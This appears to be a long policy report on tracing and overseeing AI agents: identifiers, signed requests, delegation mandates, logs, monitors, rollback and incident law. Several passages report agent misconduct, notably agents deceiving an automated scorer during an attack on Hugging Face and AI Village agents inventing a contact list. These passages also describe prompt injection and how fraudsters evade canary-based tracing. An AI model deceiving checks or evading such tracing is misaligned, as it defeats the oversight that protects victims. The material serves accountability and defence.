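The history of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and later became TrustARC, gives reason to doubt certification. TRUSTe claimed to verify sites' privacy policies, but Connolly and others reported in 2014 that it often made no checks. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues, who cite both studies in their 2025 paper, call this adverse selection. A site that customers have reason to distrust gains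 the most from a certificate, and a careless certifier won't reject it.

They reply that governments or others could oversee the certifiers and require them to disclose how they check. A certificate should also claim only what someone can establish, so it can't promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Some customers can skip the certificate and test the result, for example by running a program that an agent wrote. A hotel can similarly wait for the money to arrive. The TRUSTe evidence therefore counts heavily against broad seals of good conduct, but much less against narrow claims that a computer can check.

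### Binding an agent to a person or company

Identity binding means authenticating a person or company, as banks do with new customers, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Without this, one person can pose as many people. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

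People who deal with an agent may also trust it more if they know they can complain to somebody. Several parties may share responsibility, such as the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them. Binding can record all of them even if nobody has decided how to divide the blame.

The name of whoever is responsible for an agent does not have to be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only when the law requires, as internet providers do when police investigate a customer. A certificate could also confirm that a real person is behind the agent without naming them.

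### How a website checks a signed request

Programs that visit websites usually send a line of text stating what they are, but any program can send any text. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a private key, while anyone can check it with the matching public key.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a way for automated programs to identify themselves by signing their web requests. The proposal is one of a set of drafts known as Web Bot Auth and builds on RFC 9421, an existing internet standard for such signatures. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Major works at Google. For the Lisbon agent, the process would go as follows.

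1. The travel company generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, the company's software selects parts of the request, such as the airline's address, and computes a signature over them with the private key.
3. The software adds headers to the request. According to the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*, one holds the signature and another lists the parts it covers. Meunier (2025) proposed a further header that tells the airline where to find the public key.
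4. The airline's server fetches the public key and checks the signature against the listed parts. The check fails if somebody has altered one of them or signed with a different key.
5. If the check succeeds, the airline knows that the request came from someone who holds the travel company's private key, and applies whatever rules it has for that company's agents.

If the signed parts include the destination and an expiry time, a thief who copies the request can't reuse it at another site or after that time.

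The signature identifies only the operator. It doesn't show which traveller the agent is working for or whether the traveller approved the booking, so the airline still depends on the travel company's records. Signing is also voluntary. An airline that rejected every unsigned request would lock out its human customers, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. An agent can therefore pass as a person by leaving its signature off.

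Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel, that could require an ID and in return allow faster or more frequent requests. They warned in 2025 that this incentive would weaken once agents could use ordinary websites well. Agents have largely reached that point. In Wu and colleagues' scam experiment, the agents completed nearly all their tasks on legitimate sites built for people.

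The current version of the proposal is still an individual draft, not a standard, although some AI companies already sign their agents' requests. An earlier version expired and, according to its archived page, had no formal standing with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

### Passing a mandate to an agent and its sub-agents

A traveller could give the agent her airline password, but then the airline's records would show only her. Bengio and colleagues' companion report favours "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that states who the agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. Under the report's principle of traceable identity, these credentials must expire, cover only stated actions and not be passed between agents at their own discretion. The agent's developer builds the system that issues them,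 and the deployer renews or withdraws them as the agent changes.

Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, has listed what each permission, or mandate, should record, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. For the Lisbon trip, the mandate would name the traveller as both the person represented and the person granting authority. These would be different people if a parent were booking for a child. The mandate would also name the agent and allow it to buy one flight and one hotel stay for under $1,200 in total. It would state whether anyone else must approve, when the permission expires, whether it is still valid and whether the agent may pass it on.

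Suppose the agent spends $700 on the flight and creates a sub-agent to book the hotel. The sub-agent should receive less authority than its parent, perhaps only permission to book one hotel for those dates, for under $500, by midnight, and without delegating further. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call this scope attenuation and hold that every step in a chain must narrow the permitted actions.

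The hotel would have to check that the traveller authorised the first agent, that the first agent authorised the second, that the second authorisation allows nothing beyond the first, and that nobody has withdrawn either authorisation. OAuth, the standard behind many "Log in with Google" buttons, handles the first check well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets the hotel verify the whole chain.

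Narrowing each grant is not enough either. If the agent created four hotel sub-agents, each with a limit of $500, every grant would be smaller than the original $1,200, but together they would allow $2,000 of spending. Someone other than the hotels has to keep a running total, because each hotel sees only its own booking.

### What existing standards and ID systems cannot check

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and rated how well existing standards work for agents. Methods for authenticating a running program are the most mature. Delegation works in simple cases, and governance consists mostly of documents that describe problems. SAML, a common way for employees to log in at work, fails completely because it was designed for a person using a browser. The review identifies five gaps, including how to check whether an action matches what the user meant and how to keep someone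 accountable as agents delegate to other agents.

Companies often don't use the tools they already have. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, a record of how the key was used can't show which agent used it.

Public services face the same gap. Eichholtzer rated how well existing infrastructure can provide the information a government service needs before letting an agent act.

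| What the service needs to know | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

Services already have three ways to check whether one person may act for another. They can keep their own records of who has authority, accept signed digital evidence, or check an official source, as Finnish websites do through the government's Suomi.fi service. None of these methods shows whether a particular payment is allowed.

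Part of that check is easy to build, because a computer can compare a price with a spending limit. Other parts require judgement. For example, it is unclear whether a mandate to book accommodation covers the $150 deposit that one agent paid in the scam experiment, and a better credential would not settle that. The user could write a more detailed mandate, but the more she has to specify, the less work the agent saves her.

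### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act under its name, which makes the agent's innocent owner appear responsible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that identifiers can expose the people who use them. If a log of agent activity leaks, attackers could learn which agents handle a lot of money and which websites they visit, then plant prompt injections on those sites.

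The usual response is to make stolen credentials less useful. A credential that expires after an hour and works for only one task limits what a thief can do, unlike the all-purpose token in the PocketOS case. Bengio and colleagues describe a further protection at Google Cloud, which ties an agent's identity to the computing environment it runs in, so a copied credential fails elsewhere. The World Bank also advises governments never to let an agent use a citizen's login.

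None of this helps when an attacker controls the agent. If a hotel's web page tricks the Lisbon agent into sending passport details to a stranger, the request still carries a genuine signature from a genuine travel company. William Zhang of the World Bank, quoted in Biometric Update, compares the problem to hosting a party for teenagers. Checking IDs at the door doesn't prevent trouble inside, so the host still has to watch what each guest does and what the group does together.

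An identifier would still help after the passport leak. The victim could use it to find the travel company, which could search its records for the hotel's instructions and warn other customers.

### Following a scam payment to its deployer

Chan and colleagues (2024) sketch how a regulator could use an identifier to investigate an agent that takes part in financial scams. The details below are invented to show what each step requires.

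A pensioner pays $480 for a phone that never arrives. The seller was an agent that ran a fake shop, answered customers' messages and moved their money to another account through a payment company. The pensioner reports the transaction number to a consumer regulator. The payment company finds the agent's transfer request in its records and reads the identifier in the header. The trace works even though the pensioner never saw the identifier, because only the payment company needs to see it.

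The regulator matches the identifier to an agent card, which names the deployer, a business that rents out shop-running agents. Asked to investigate, the deployer locates the instance, finds payments from 37 other buyers and shuts the agent down. Because the agent's ID also covers its sub-agents, the deployer can stop the three that were writing fake reviews. Identity binding links the agent to the customer who set up the shop, and the deployer or an intermediary releases the customer's name after a proper legal request.

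Without the identifier, investigators might still find the person responsible by tracing the money from bank to bank. The identifier's main advantages are that it is faster and that it also leads investigators to the other 37 buyers, some of whom may not have realised that the shop was fake.

The trace fails if the fraudster avoids any of these steps. He could use somebody else's identity, or pay a person with no assets to register the agent. He could also download a freely available model and run the agent himself, so no deployer would attach an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large operations of this kind, but a single fake shop would be too small to notice.

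### Tracing an agent without an identifier

Many fraudsters may still rent a model, because the strongest ones are usually available only from the companies that host them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to trace agents that carry no identifier. An investigator plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent's software passes the text to the model, and the AI company's logs record it under the customer's account. The investigator then gives the company the canary and the approximate time, and the company searches its logs for matching sessions.

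In the pensioner's case, an investigator could write to the fake shop and mention a made-up order code. If the fraudster has not tried to hide, the investigator can find the code with a simple text search. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in conversations and in responses from practice servers, but codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when an agent's software shortened the page before passing it on.

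A fraudster who expects this can have another program rewrite every message before it is sent, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also planted signals in the meaning or style of the text, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. Each trait is common on its own, so they used combinations, which are rarer. For conversations, the investigator secretly picks five traits from a list of 30, and the company reports a match if a trained classifier finds enough of them in a session. The share of marked sessions recovered depended on how the agent's owner tried to evade detection.

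| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Rewriting by someone who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most in practice. If 10,000 sessions were active at the time, a 10.6% error rate would flag about 1,060 unrelated sessions along with the right one. A stricter setting for web pages, which requires six of seven planted traits to match, would flag about 23 unrelated sessions but miss the right one almost a quarter of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for the company's staff to review. They also want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies and to keep a record of them.

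Trying to avoid being traced also has drawbacks. When someone who knew the list of nine planted traits rewrote the messages to hide them, 84.7% of conversations were still traceable. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which a fraudster needs to keep a conversation going. An owner could instead discard every message that shows too many of the listed traits, but in one test this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations.

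These results come from computer-generated conversations, public web pages and practice hacking exercises, not from a company's live logs. The marked web pages were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. The method fails if the fraudster runs the model himself or if the company keeps no logs, and some companies promise business customers that they will keep none. Chocron and colleagues illustrate the method with the Hugging Face attack, which fits it fairly well. OpenAI hosted the model, so a planted file name could have led to the agents if Hugging Face had known to ask OpenAI. An investigator who didn't know which company to ask would have to ask every large AI company.

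### Hiding the owner from businesses

An identifier that helps the pensioner also makes it easier to watch everyone else. As agents take over more of people's errands, records of what agents do reveal more about their users' lives. Chan and colleagues point out that these records may be easier to collect than records of what people do themselves, because they pass through a few large deployers. Governments or companies could abuse them. Whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent partner have good reasons to stay anonymous.

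Chan and colleagues propose limiting how much information each party can see. A researcher might receive only totals, while an investigator with a compelling reason might obtain one person's records with an independent party's approval. Similarly, American regulators already collect identifying details only from commodity traders whose trades exceed a certain size. These rules govern the use of information that somebody already holds, so they protect people only while the holder obeys them.

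China has built a system that withholds the owner's name from businesses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes how the system divides the link between agent and owner across two government bodies. The owner proves her identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry then sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under the economic planning agency. The center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person. The agent can then prove this to any online service that asks, one request at a time, without revealing who the person is.

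The center can link the agent to a reference number, but only the ministry can link that number to a name, so a hacker or dishonest official at either body would find only half of the connection. To trace the fake shop, a legal authority would compel the center to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to name the person behind it. The pensioner could not find out the seller's name herself and would have to persuade the authorities to act.

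He and colleagues argue that this keeps the part of accountability that matters most in law, which is that a victim has somebody to sue. Close monitoring, public reputations and preventive limits all help, but they don't provide that.

Both bodies belong to the same state, and nothing technical stops a government from improperly compelling both. The person traced receives no notice. Each body keeps its own log, but no overseer can currently combine the two to check for abuse, because combining them would reunite the halves that the system keeps apart. He and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also expect a black market in people willing to register agents for others, as has happened with other real-name systems. Sub-agents can share their parent's key, so a trace may lead only to a group of agents, not to the one that did the harm.

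Each agent has a permanent public address, so shops can recognise an agent when it returns and share information about it with each other. The privacy protection would make little difference in many purchases anyway, since an airline needs the passenger's name and a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel.

Most of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations involved in the system, and they wrote it before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence of how the system performs. Registration is voluntary under present law, although services can refuse unregistered agents. He and colleagues argue that holding names in escrow with the state makes sense where people have more to fear from companies than from the government, and only if courts can restrain the authority that does the tracing. They advise against escrow if courts can't. They leave open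 whether China meets that condition, although the system's value to its users mostly depends on it.

Unlike the Chinese system, the European Union's digital identity wallet lets people choose what to reveal. This protects them better from the state, but a fraudster would choose to reveal nothing. A third design would require several independent bodies to combine cryptographic keys before anyone could learn a person's name. He and colleagues accept that this design would resist abuse better than the Chinese system, but note that the state would probably appoint those bodies too.

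### Tracing across borders

Bengio and colleagues report that the United States, China and Singapore are working on identity for agents. China also plans a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer and certificates. If these systems develop separately, an identifier from one country may be useless in another. He and colleagues predict a deeper split, because a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet its own legal standards.

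The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, launched a group in July 2026 to prepare common rules for agents' identity and authority. Fifty-four governments support the group, but it can only pass its proposals to the bodies that write standards. For now, a pensioner in Singapore whose money went to an agent registered abroad would depend on the police in both countries agreeing to cooperate.

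## What should be recorded, watched and reversible when an agent acts?

An identifier can lead an investigator to the company that operates an agent, but she also needs a record of the agent's actions to find out what it did. Somebody must also be able to stop the agent or undo its work to limit the damage. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper on visibility deals mainly with recording and watching, and their 2025 paper on infrastructure adds ways to intervene, reverse actions and report failures. Many of these ideas resemble measures that banks already use.

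Suppose a software company uses a rented model to run a bookkeeping agent for a dental practice. Every Monday the agent pays the practice's suppliers. It creates a sub-agent to read the invoices, collects the amounts and asks the practice's bank to make the transfers. One Monday the sub-agent reads a dental laboratory's invoice for $4,860 and outputs $8,460. The bank transfers that amount, so the laboratory receives $3,600 too much.

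### Activity logs

An activity log records an agent's inputs and actions so that people can reconstruct events afterwards. The entries for this payment might look like this.

| Time | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Software company | Main agent creates a sub-agent to read 23 invoices |
| 09:14:31 | Software company | Sub-agent opens the laboratory's invoice, total $4,860 |
| 09:14:33 | Software company | Sub-agent outputs "amount due $8,460" |
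| 09:15:10 | Software company | Main agent requests a transfer of $8,460 |
| 09:15:11 | Bank | Bank accepts the request and sends the money |

The second and third entries reveal the error. A less detailed log might show only that the agent paid 23 invoices, which would hide it. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe logs that range from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a record of everything it does, which a regulator might require in a high-risk setting. Logs can also cover the model's written reasoning, changes to the agent's memory and updates to the model. As with agent cards, more detailed logs cost more and reduce privacy.

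The bank's log is accurate but doesn't help much here, because the bank received a valid request for $8,460 and carried it out. Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to be better for understanding an agent's overall behaviour, and tool providers' logs for understanding the tool's effects. The bank has its own reasons to keep a log, such as detecting abuse of its payment service.

How long to keep a log depends on how long the harm takes to appear. The practice would probably discover the overpayment within a month, when the laboratory sends a statement. The hiring agent that stopped advertising in outlying towns could do harm for years before anyone compared the records. By then the company may have replaced it with a new agent with the same instructions and memory. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that some logs must outlast the agent, and that investigators may need to combine the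 logs of an agent and its successor.

Sub-agents make this harder because each may have only part of the relevant information. Each needs its own identifier in the log, and Reid and colleagues also recommend recording the messages that agents pass to each other. Even then, an investigation can fail because the record has gaps, or because it is complete but too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Sometimes no single step is decisive, as when the practice runs out of cash because its agents made forty payments on the same day that were each sensible on their own.

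Records also need to show where information came from. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. In 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. If the system had labelled the file with its creator and source, agents and people could have seen that it was not based on a real list.

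Companies also need to agree on how to join their logs. The bank and the software company may use different reference numbers for the same payment, and either could alter its own records. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents, a common log that makes tampering detectable, and a digital signature from each company on its own entries. A signature commits the company to its version of an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

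### Real-time monitoring

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen so that some can be flagged or blocked. Software usually has to do this because people cannot keep up. Monitoring does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy of the conversation.

Because the software must decide immediately, it works best with clear rules, such as a list of forbidden tools, a cap on usage or a ban on sending out card numbers. The dental practice has a rule that blocks payments above $10,000, but the faulty transfer is below that limit. A rule that compared each payment with the invoice total would have caught it, if somebody had anticipated this kind of mistake. The software could also flag anomalies, such as a payment nearly twice the laboratory's usual bill, but it would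 then flag large genuine orders too.

Even a clear rule fails if the agent applies an old version of it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again at the moment of purchase would prevent this.

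Real-time monitoring is poorly suited to slow, spread-out harms. No single decision by the hiring agent broke a rule, and Chan and colleagues point out that the worst effects of such agents may become apparent only when someone compares many companies. That comparison requires stored records. Researchers can also use the records to write better monitoring rules, so recording and monitoring work best together.

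Some harms involve many agents but happen quickly enough to catch. If the software company's agents misread the same invoice layout at hundreds of practices, the bank could see a sudden rise in overpayments that no single practice could see. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also look for agents whose prices move together, which may be a sign of collusion.

They also suggest flagging agents that gain a lot of influence, for example by making large transactions, using a lot of computing power, running many sub-agents or connecting to many physical systems at once. None of this is necessarily harmful, but it increases the damage if the agent fails. Flagging transfers above a set threshold could therefore both protect a dental practice from an expensive mistake and reveal an agent accumulating resources nobody meant it to have.

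### Stopping an agent, and the people who review it

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term "oversight layer" for a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, combined with an interface for intervening. The user, a manager or another trusted automated system could then reject an action or give the agent information it lacks. At the dental practice, the layer could hold the $8,460 payment and ask the manager to approve it.

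If the screen shows the manager only the laboratory's name and the amount, she may well approve the payment, because the practice does owe the laboratory money. If it shows the invoice beside the payment, she can find the error in seconds. The system can also record her approval, which Chan and colleagues consider an advantage because it helps establish responsibility. But that record also gives the software company a reason to ask for approvals that nobody can realistically review, to shift blame to the customer.

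Stopping an agent may not stop its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues advise passing the shutdown signal down to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

Some evidence on how people review agents comes from programmers, who were among the first to use them heavily. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They agreed on a plan with it, divided the work into small tasks and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They could then watch the agent work and review the result.

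Most developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked usually skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was reasonable because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the result was easier to check. Some developers also found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This counts against one benefit Chan and colleagues hoped for from an oversight layer, that a person could help a stuck agent without restarting it.

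Reviewing the result was difficult too. The developers had not written the code, so it took them longer to understand, and after each correction they had to check all of it again in case the agent had changed something else. Some still read every line when other people's work depended on the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that developers used in their reviews:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
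- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they knew little about the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models as a reason for caution about such agreement. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

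Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. Reid and colleagues worry more that reviewers will tire, as Mitchell and colleagues also warn. Reid's team recommends limiting how much each person reviews, sending people only the consequential or irreversible actions, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. For example, the software company could occasionally show the dental practice false invoices and measure how often the manager approves them.

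The study has limits. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents did shorter tasks. What the developers said they do may also differ from what they actually do. The dental practice's manager would have an easier job than the programmers, because she only has to compare two numbers.

### A separate entrance for agents

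The bank could also set up an agent channel, the separate entrance that Chan and colleagues suggest as a way to require IDs. Hospitals similarly put medical systems on separate networks so that an attack on one doesn't expose the others. If the bank discovered that the software company's agents were overpaying suppliers, it could close the channel while customers kept paying through the website. It could also set rules just for that channel, such as a waiting period for every transfer.

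A channel for agents can also make attacks harder, because a simple interface has fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a web page. Ordinary text can still carry one, though.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a channel does little if few agents use it. It may also be hard to tell agents from other software, especially when agents write programs that make requests for them. If a customer acts faster than a person could, a bank could treat it as a probable agent and apply stricter checks, which would create a kind of channel without new technology. Oversight layers don't depend on wide adoption, because a company that adds one benefits even if no other company does.

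### Undoing the transfer

Rollback means voiding or undoing an agent's action. It is easiest inside a single system, where software can save a copy of its state before the agent acts and restore it later. The software company could correct the practice's accounts this way. The money is harder to recover, because the practice's bank cannot simply take it back from the laboratory. Reid and colleagues observe that once an action crosses from one organisation to another, undoing it depends on cooperation, a contract's dispute procedure or the law, all of which are much slower than an agent.

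One solution is to delay when the action becomes final. With a 24-hour clearance period, the practice could cancel the transfer if the manager noticed the error on Monday evening. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions works the same way. But the laboratory would wait longer for its money, and an agent that can agree a deal in seconds loses much of its advantage if the deal takes a day to settle. Reserving longer delays for large or unusual payments would reduce these drawbacks.

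The party that has to give something back may resist. Chan and colleagues note that online shops would find it harder to predict demand if customers' agents cancelled orders at unpredictable rates. Governments might then have to require rollbacks, as the United States does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Easy reversal can also make people careless, since the practice has less reason to check payments if the bank will always undo them. Chan and colleagues suggest countering this with insurance terms, such as charging the user a premium or a fixed share of each loss.

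Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent had sent the laboratory a list of patients, the practice could ask the laboratory to delete the list but could not make anyone forget the names. An injury caused by an agent controlling a robot cannot be undone either. For such actions, approval beforehand matters much more than rollback.

### Incident reports and the law

Once the practice finds the error, it will probably call the laboratory and the software company. Other practices may have the same problem, but they will hear about it only if someone passes the information on. Incident reporting is meant to do this by collecting accounts of failures, discarding the worthless ones and giving the rest to people who can act on them.

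Chan and colleagues propose letting agents file reports too. The laboratory's own agent might detect the overpayment before any person did. This would be most useful for agents that people run on their own computers, because no deployer is watching and the only witnesses may be those who deal with the agents. But agents can also produce convincing false reports, and an attacker could flood a regulator with them to distract it from a real incident. Requiring a verified person behind each report would help, but it would make reporting less anonymous.

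In 2025, Chan and colleagues knew of no reporting system for AI that committed a government or the industry to respond. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that no central collection yet existed of the subtler failures that companies discover internally. Reporting alone may not achieve much. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow.

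The law now requires some reports, mostly about severe harm.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days of learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
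| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. They are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model using deception to escape its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

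The overpaid invoice clearly falls outside all of these rules. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not count as loss of control under SB 53 either, because nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because some agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that materially increased a catastrophic risk. The near misses before the attack would be even less likely to qualify, although those are the events other companies could have learned from in time.

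Article 12 of the AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be ample for the overpayment but probably too short for the hiring agent, whose effects took years to appear.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses named in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that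 already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers the same high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The duty on developers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, so the hiring agent would need logs. An agent that pays invoices probably would not need them. A company could still keep them, and the dental practice would have good reason to require them in the contract.

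### Who holds the records?

The practice may also want fewer records, because its invoices could name the patients for whom the laboratory made crowns, and a detailed log would copy those names. European data protection law may treat such a log as personal data, which would limit what the software company can do with it.

Business customers have long asked for contracts under which AI companies store nothing. In 2024, Chan and colleagues described services that offered some customers no logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons. Some providers still monitored for abuse in real time, while others also let customers switch off the safety filters. If nothing about the dental practice's payment had been stored, real-time monitoring could still have blocked it, but after the transfer no one could have established whether the sub-agent misread a clear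 invoice or received a badly scanned one.

The practice could keep the log itself, which would protect its patients and still allow an investigation. This arrangement depends on the customer being honest. A fraudster running a fake shop would delete the evidence against him, so a regulator would want someone else to hold his log. Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which representatives accountable to users decide who may see the records.

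The access limits that Chan and colleagues propose for identifying details also suit logs. An investigator resolving the overpayment needs full details of that payment, but not the rest of the practice's history. A government that wants to know how widely businesses use agents needs only totals. Stein and colleagues point to an existing model in Britain, where payment companies send aggregated data to the national statistics office. Such totals could show a rise in agents' payment errors, but they could not help the practice recover its $3,600.

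Holding the records also gives a company power. In a dispute over the payment, the software company would have the only evidence of its own agent's mistake, and the practice would have to ask for it. A common log that reveals tampering would reduce this advantage because the company could not quietly change an entry, though it could still record too little.

The larger concern is market concentration. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved deployers that keep logs, customers would feel strong pressure to use those few companies, and the surveillance risk that identifiers already create would grow. Extending the logging duty to cloud companies, to cover agents people run themselves, would make this worse because a handful of companies dominate that market. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, or requiring records only for high-risk tools and larger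 businesses while exempting personal use. Under the second approach, a small dental practice might keep its privacy but have no right to a log when a payment goes wrong.

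## How many of these measures do agents on the market carry?

The dental practice could ask for logs in its contract, but its manager would first need to know which agents keep a record she can read and which she can stop halfway through a task. The most detailed public comparison is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. The index covers 30 products, with 45 fields for each, from where the company is incorporated to how a user can stop the agent.

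The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept products that the public can use without programming, that handle general tasks, and that attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which click and type on websites, and 13 are platforms on which businesses set up their own agents. They used only information that was public by 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. Companies then had four weeks to correct the drafts. Just under a quarter replied, and only four made substantive comments.

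| Measure | Findings for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Identifying the agent to websites | 7 publish stable identifying text and internet addresses; 6 look like an ordinary Chrome browser |
| Signing requests so that websites can verify them | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Showing users what the agent did | 10 show detailed actions and reasoning; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
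| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way; 4 that can run by themselves document none |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 document it |

Stopping an agent is the most widely documented of these measures, but on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A dental practice on such a platform would have to halt its appointment bookings to stop one wrong payment. Users of two of the five browser agents can't easily step in until the task is finished.

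The monitoring field appears to cover what users can see, since the entry for Claude Code is about users seeing how much of the model's working memory they have used. The monitoring figure therefore doesn't show that 12 companies fail to monitor their own agents. None of the 45 fields covers whether a user can undo an agent's actions or how long the deployer keeps its logs.

Eight of the fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries are blank, as mentioned earlier. One of these fields covers known incidents, so a few of the blanks may mean that there were none to report, but most are gaps in safety information. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, although nine agents had published capability scores. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself and not just on the underlying model. A report on the model would have been little help to PocketOS,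 where much of the danger came from the access token that the agent found.

Public information was missing for 44% of the safety entries on chat assistants, 60% of those on browser agents and 66% of those on business platforms. The two types with the most missing information also work with the most autonomy, though business agents do so only once they are running.

### What a survey of documents can miss

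Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some products' interfaces, but they didn't test how any agent behaved. A blank entry means they found nothing, but the company may have done the work privately. For example, only one of the five Chinese companies in the Index publishes a safety framework, but the others may have unpublished ones.

A filled entry can also mislead. A documented stop button might not stop everything, as OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July showed. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, publishes the text that identifies its programs to websites, but Cloudflare reported in 2025 that undeclared Perplexity programs were using generic text to get past websites' blocks.

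The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so it would probably exclude the dental practice's bookkeeping agent and the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may be insufficient and that governments may need to set requirements. The evidence supports the first point well, because customers comparing products can use only what companies publish. The survey could not test whether a reporting requirement would also lead companies to build safer agents.

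### Must Comet identify itself to Amazon?

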